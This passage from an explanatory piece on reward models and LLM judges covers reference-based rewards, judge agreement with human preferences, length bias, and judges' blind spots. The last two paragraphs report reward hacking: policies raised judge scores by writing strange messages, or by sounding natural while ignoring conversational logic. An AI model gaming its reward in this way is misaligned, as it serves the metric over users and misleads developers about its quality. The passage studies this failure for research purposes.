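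RLVRR uses more carefully chosen matching targets than BLEU, but it still gives little credit to a good reply that takes a different approach. A different fix for the wifi would contain few of the keywords, while "Don't roll back the driver" would match one of them perfectly despite reversing the reference's advice.

### Errors in judges and reward models

Most of these tests use human preferences as the standard, but those preferences are noisy. On Lyu and colleagues' pairs, one person agreed with the majority of the other three 67.0% of the time, while Llama-70B with a human reference agreed 67.9% of the time. The judge predicts the majority about as well as a person does, but the majority may still be wrong. Agreement among judges doesn't prove that they are right either. RefEval raised that agreement from 76.6% to 81.4% across the 11 models, but judges that share a reference can also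 share its mistakes.

Bias toward longer replies is a persistent problem. Lyu and colleagues measured how much more often each judge chose the longer reply over the shorter one, on pairs balanced for length. Llama-70B had the smallest bias of the four judges, and the human reference reduced it further, to 1.4 percentage points. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, replies from the policy trained with a reward model kept getting longer, whereas RLVRR's replies grew at first and then became shorter. A reference provides an indication of a reasonable length, which a reward model has to infer from past choices.

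Judges can also fail to detect the quality a developer wants to reward. In *Echo-N1*, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 distinguished human messages from machine-written ones with only 42% to 51% accuracy. When the researchers used such a judge as the reward, the score kept rising while the policy wrote increasingly strange messages. Their own empathy judge was 93.3% accurate on familiar material, but only 69.0% accurate on replies from a model absent from its training data.

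Even accuracy on a test set was a poor predictor of which judge would work as a reward. Zhang and colleagues trained two judges of human-likeness, one that saw only the message and one that also saw the conversation. Both were about 90% accurate on ordinary examples. On deceptive messages collected from earlier reward hacking, the message-only judge was 90.6% accurate and the other only 31.3%. Yet the message-only judge was unusable in training because the policy learned to sound natural while ignoring the logic of the conversation, so the researchers kept the one that saw the conversation.
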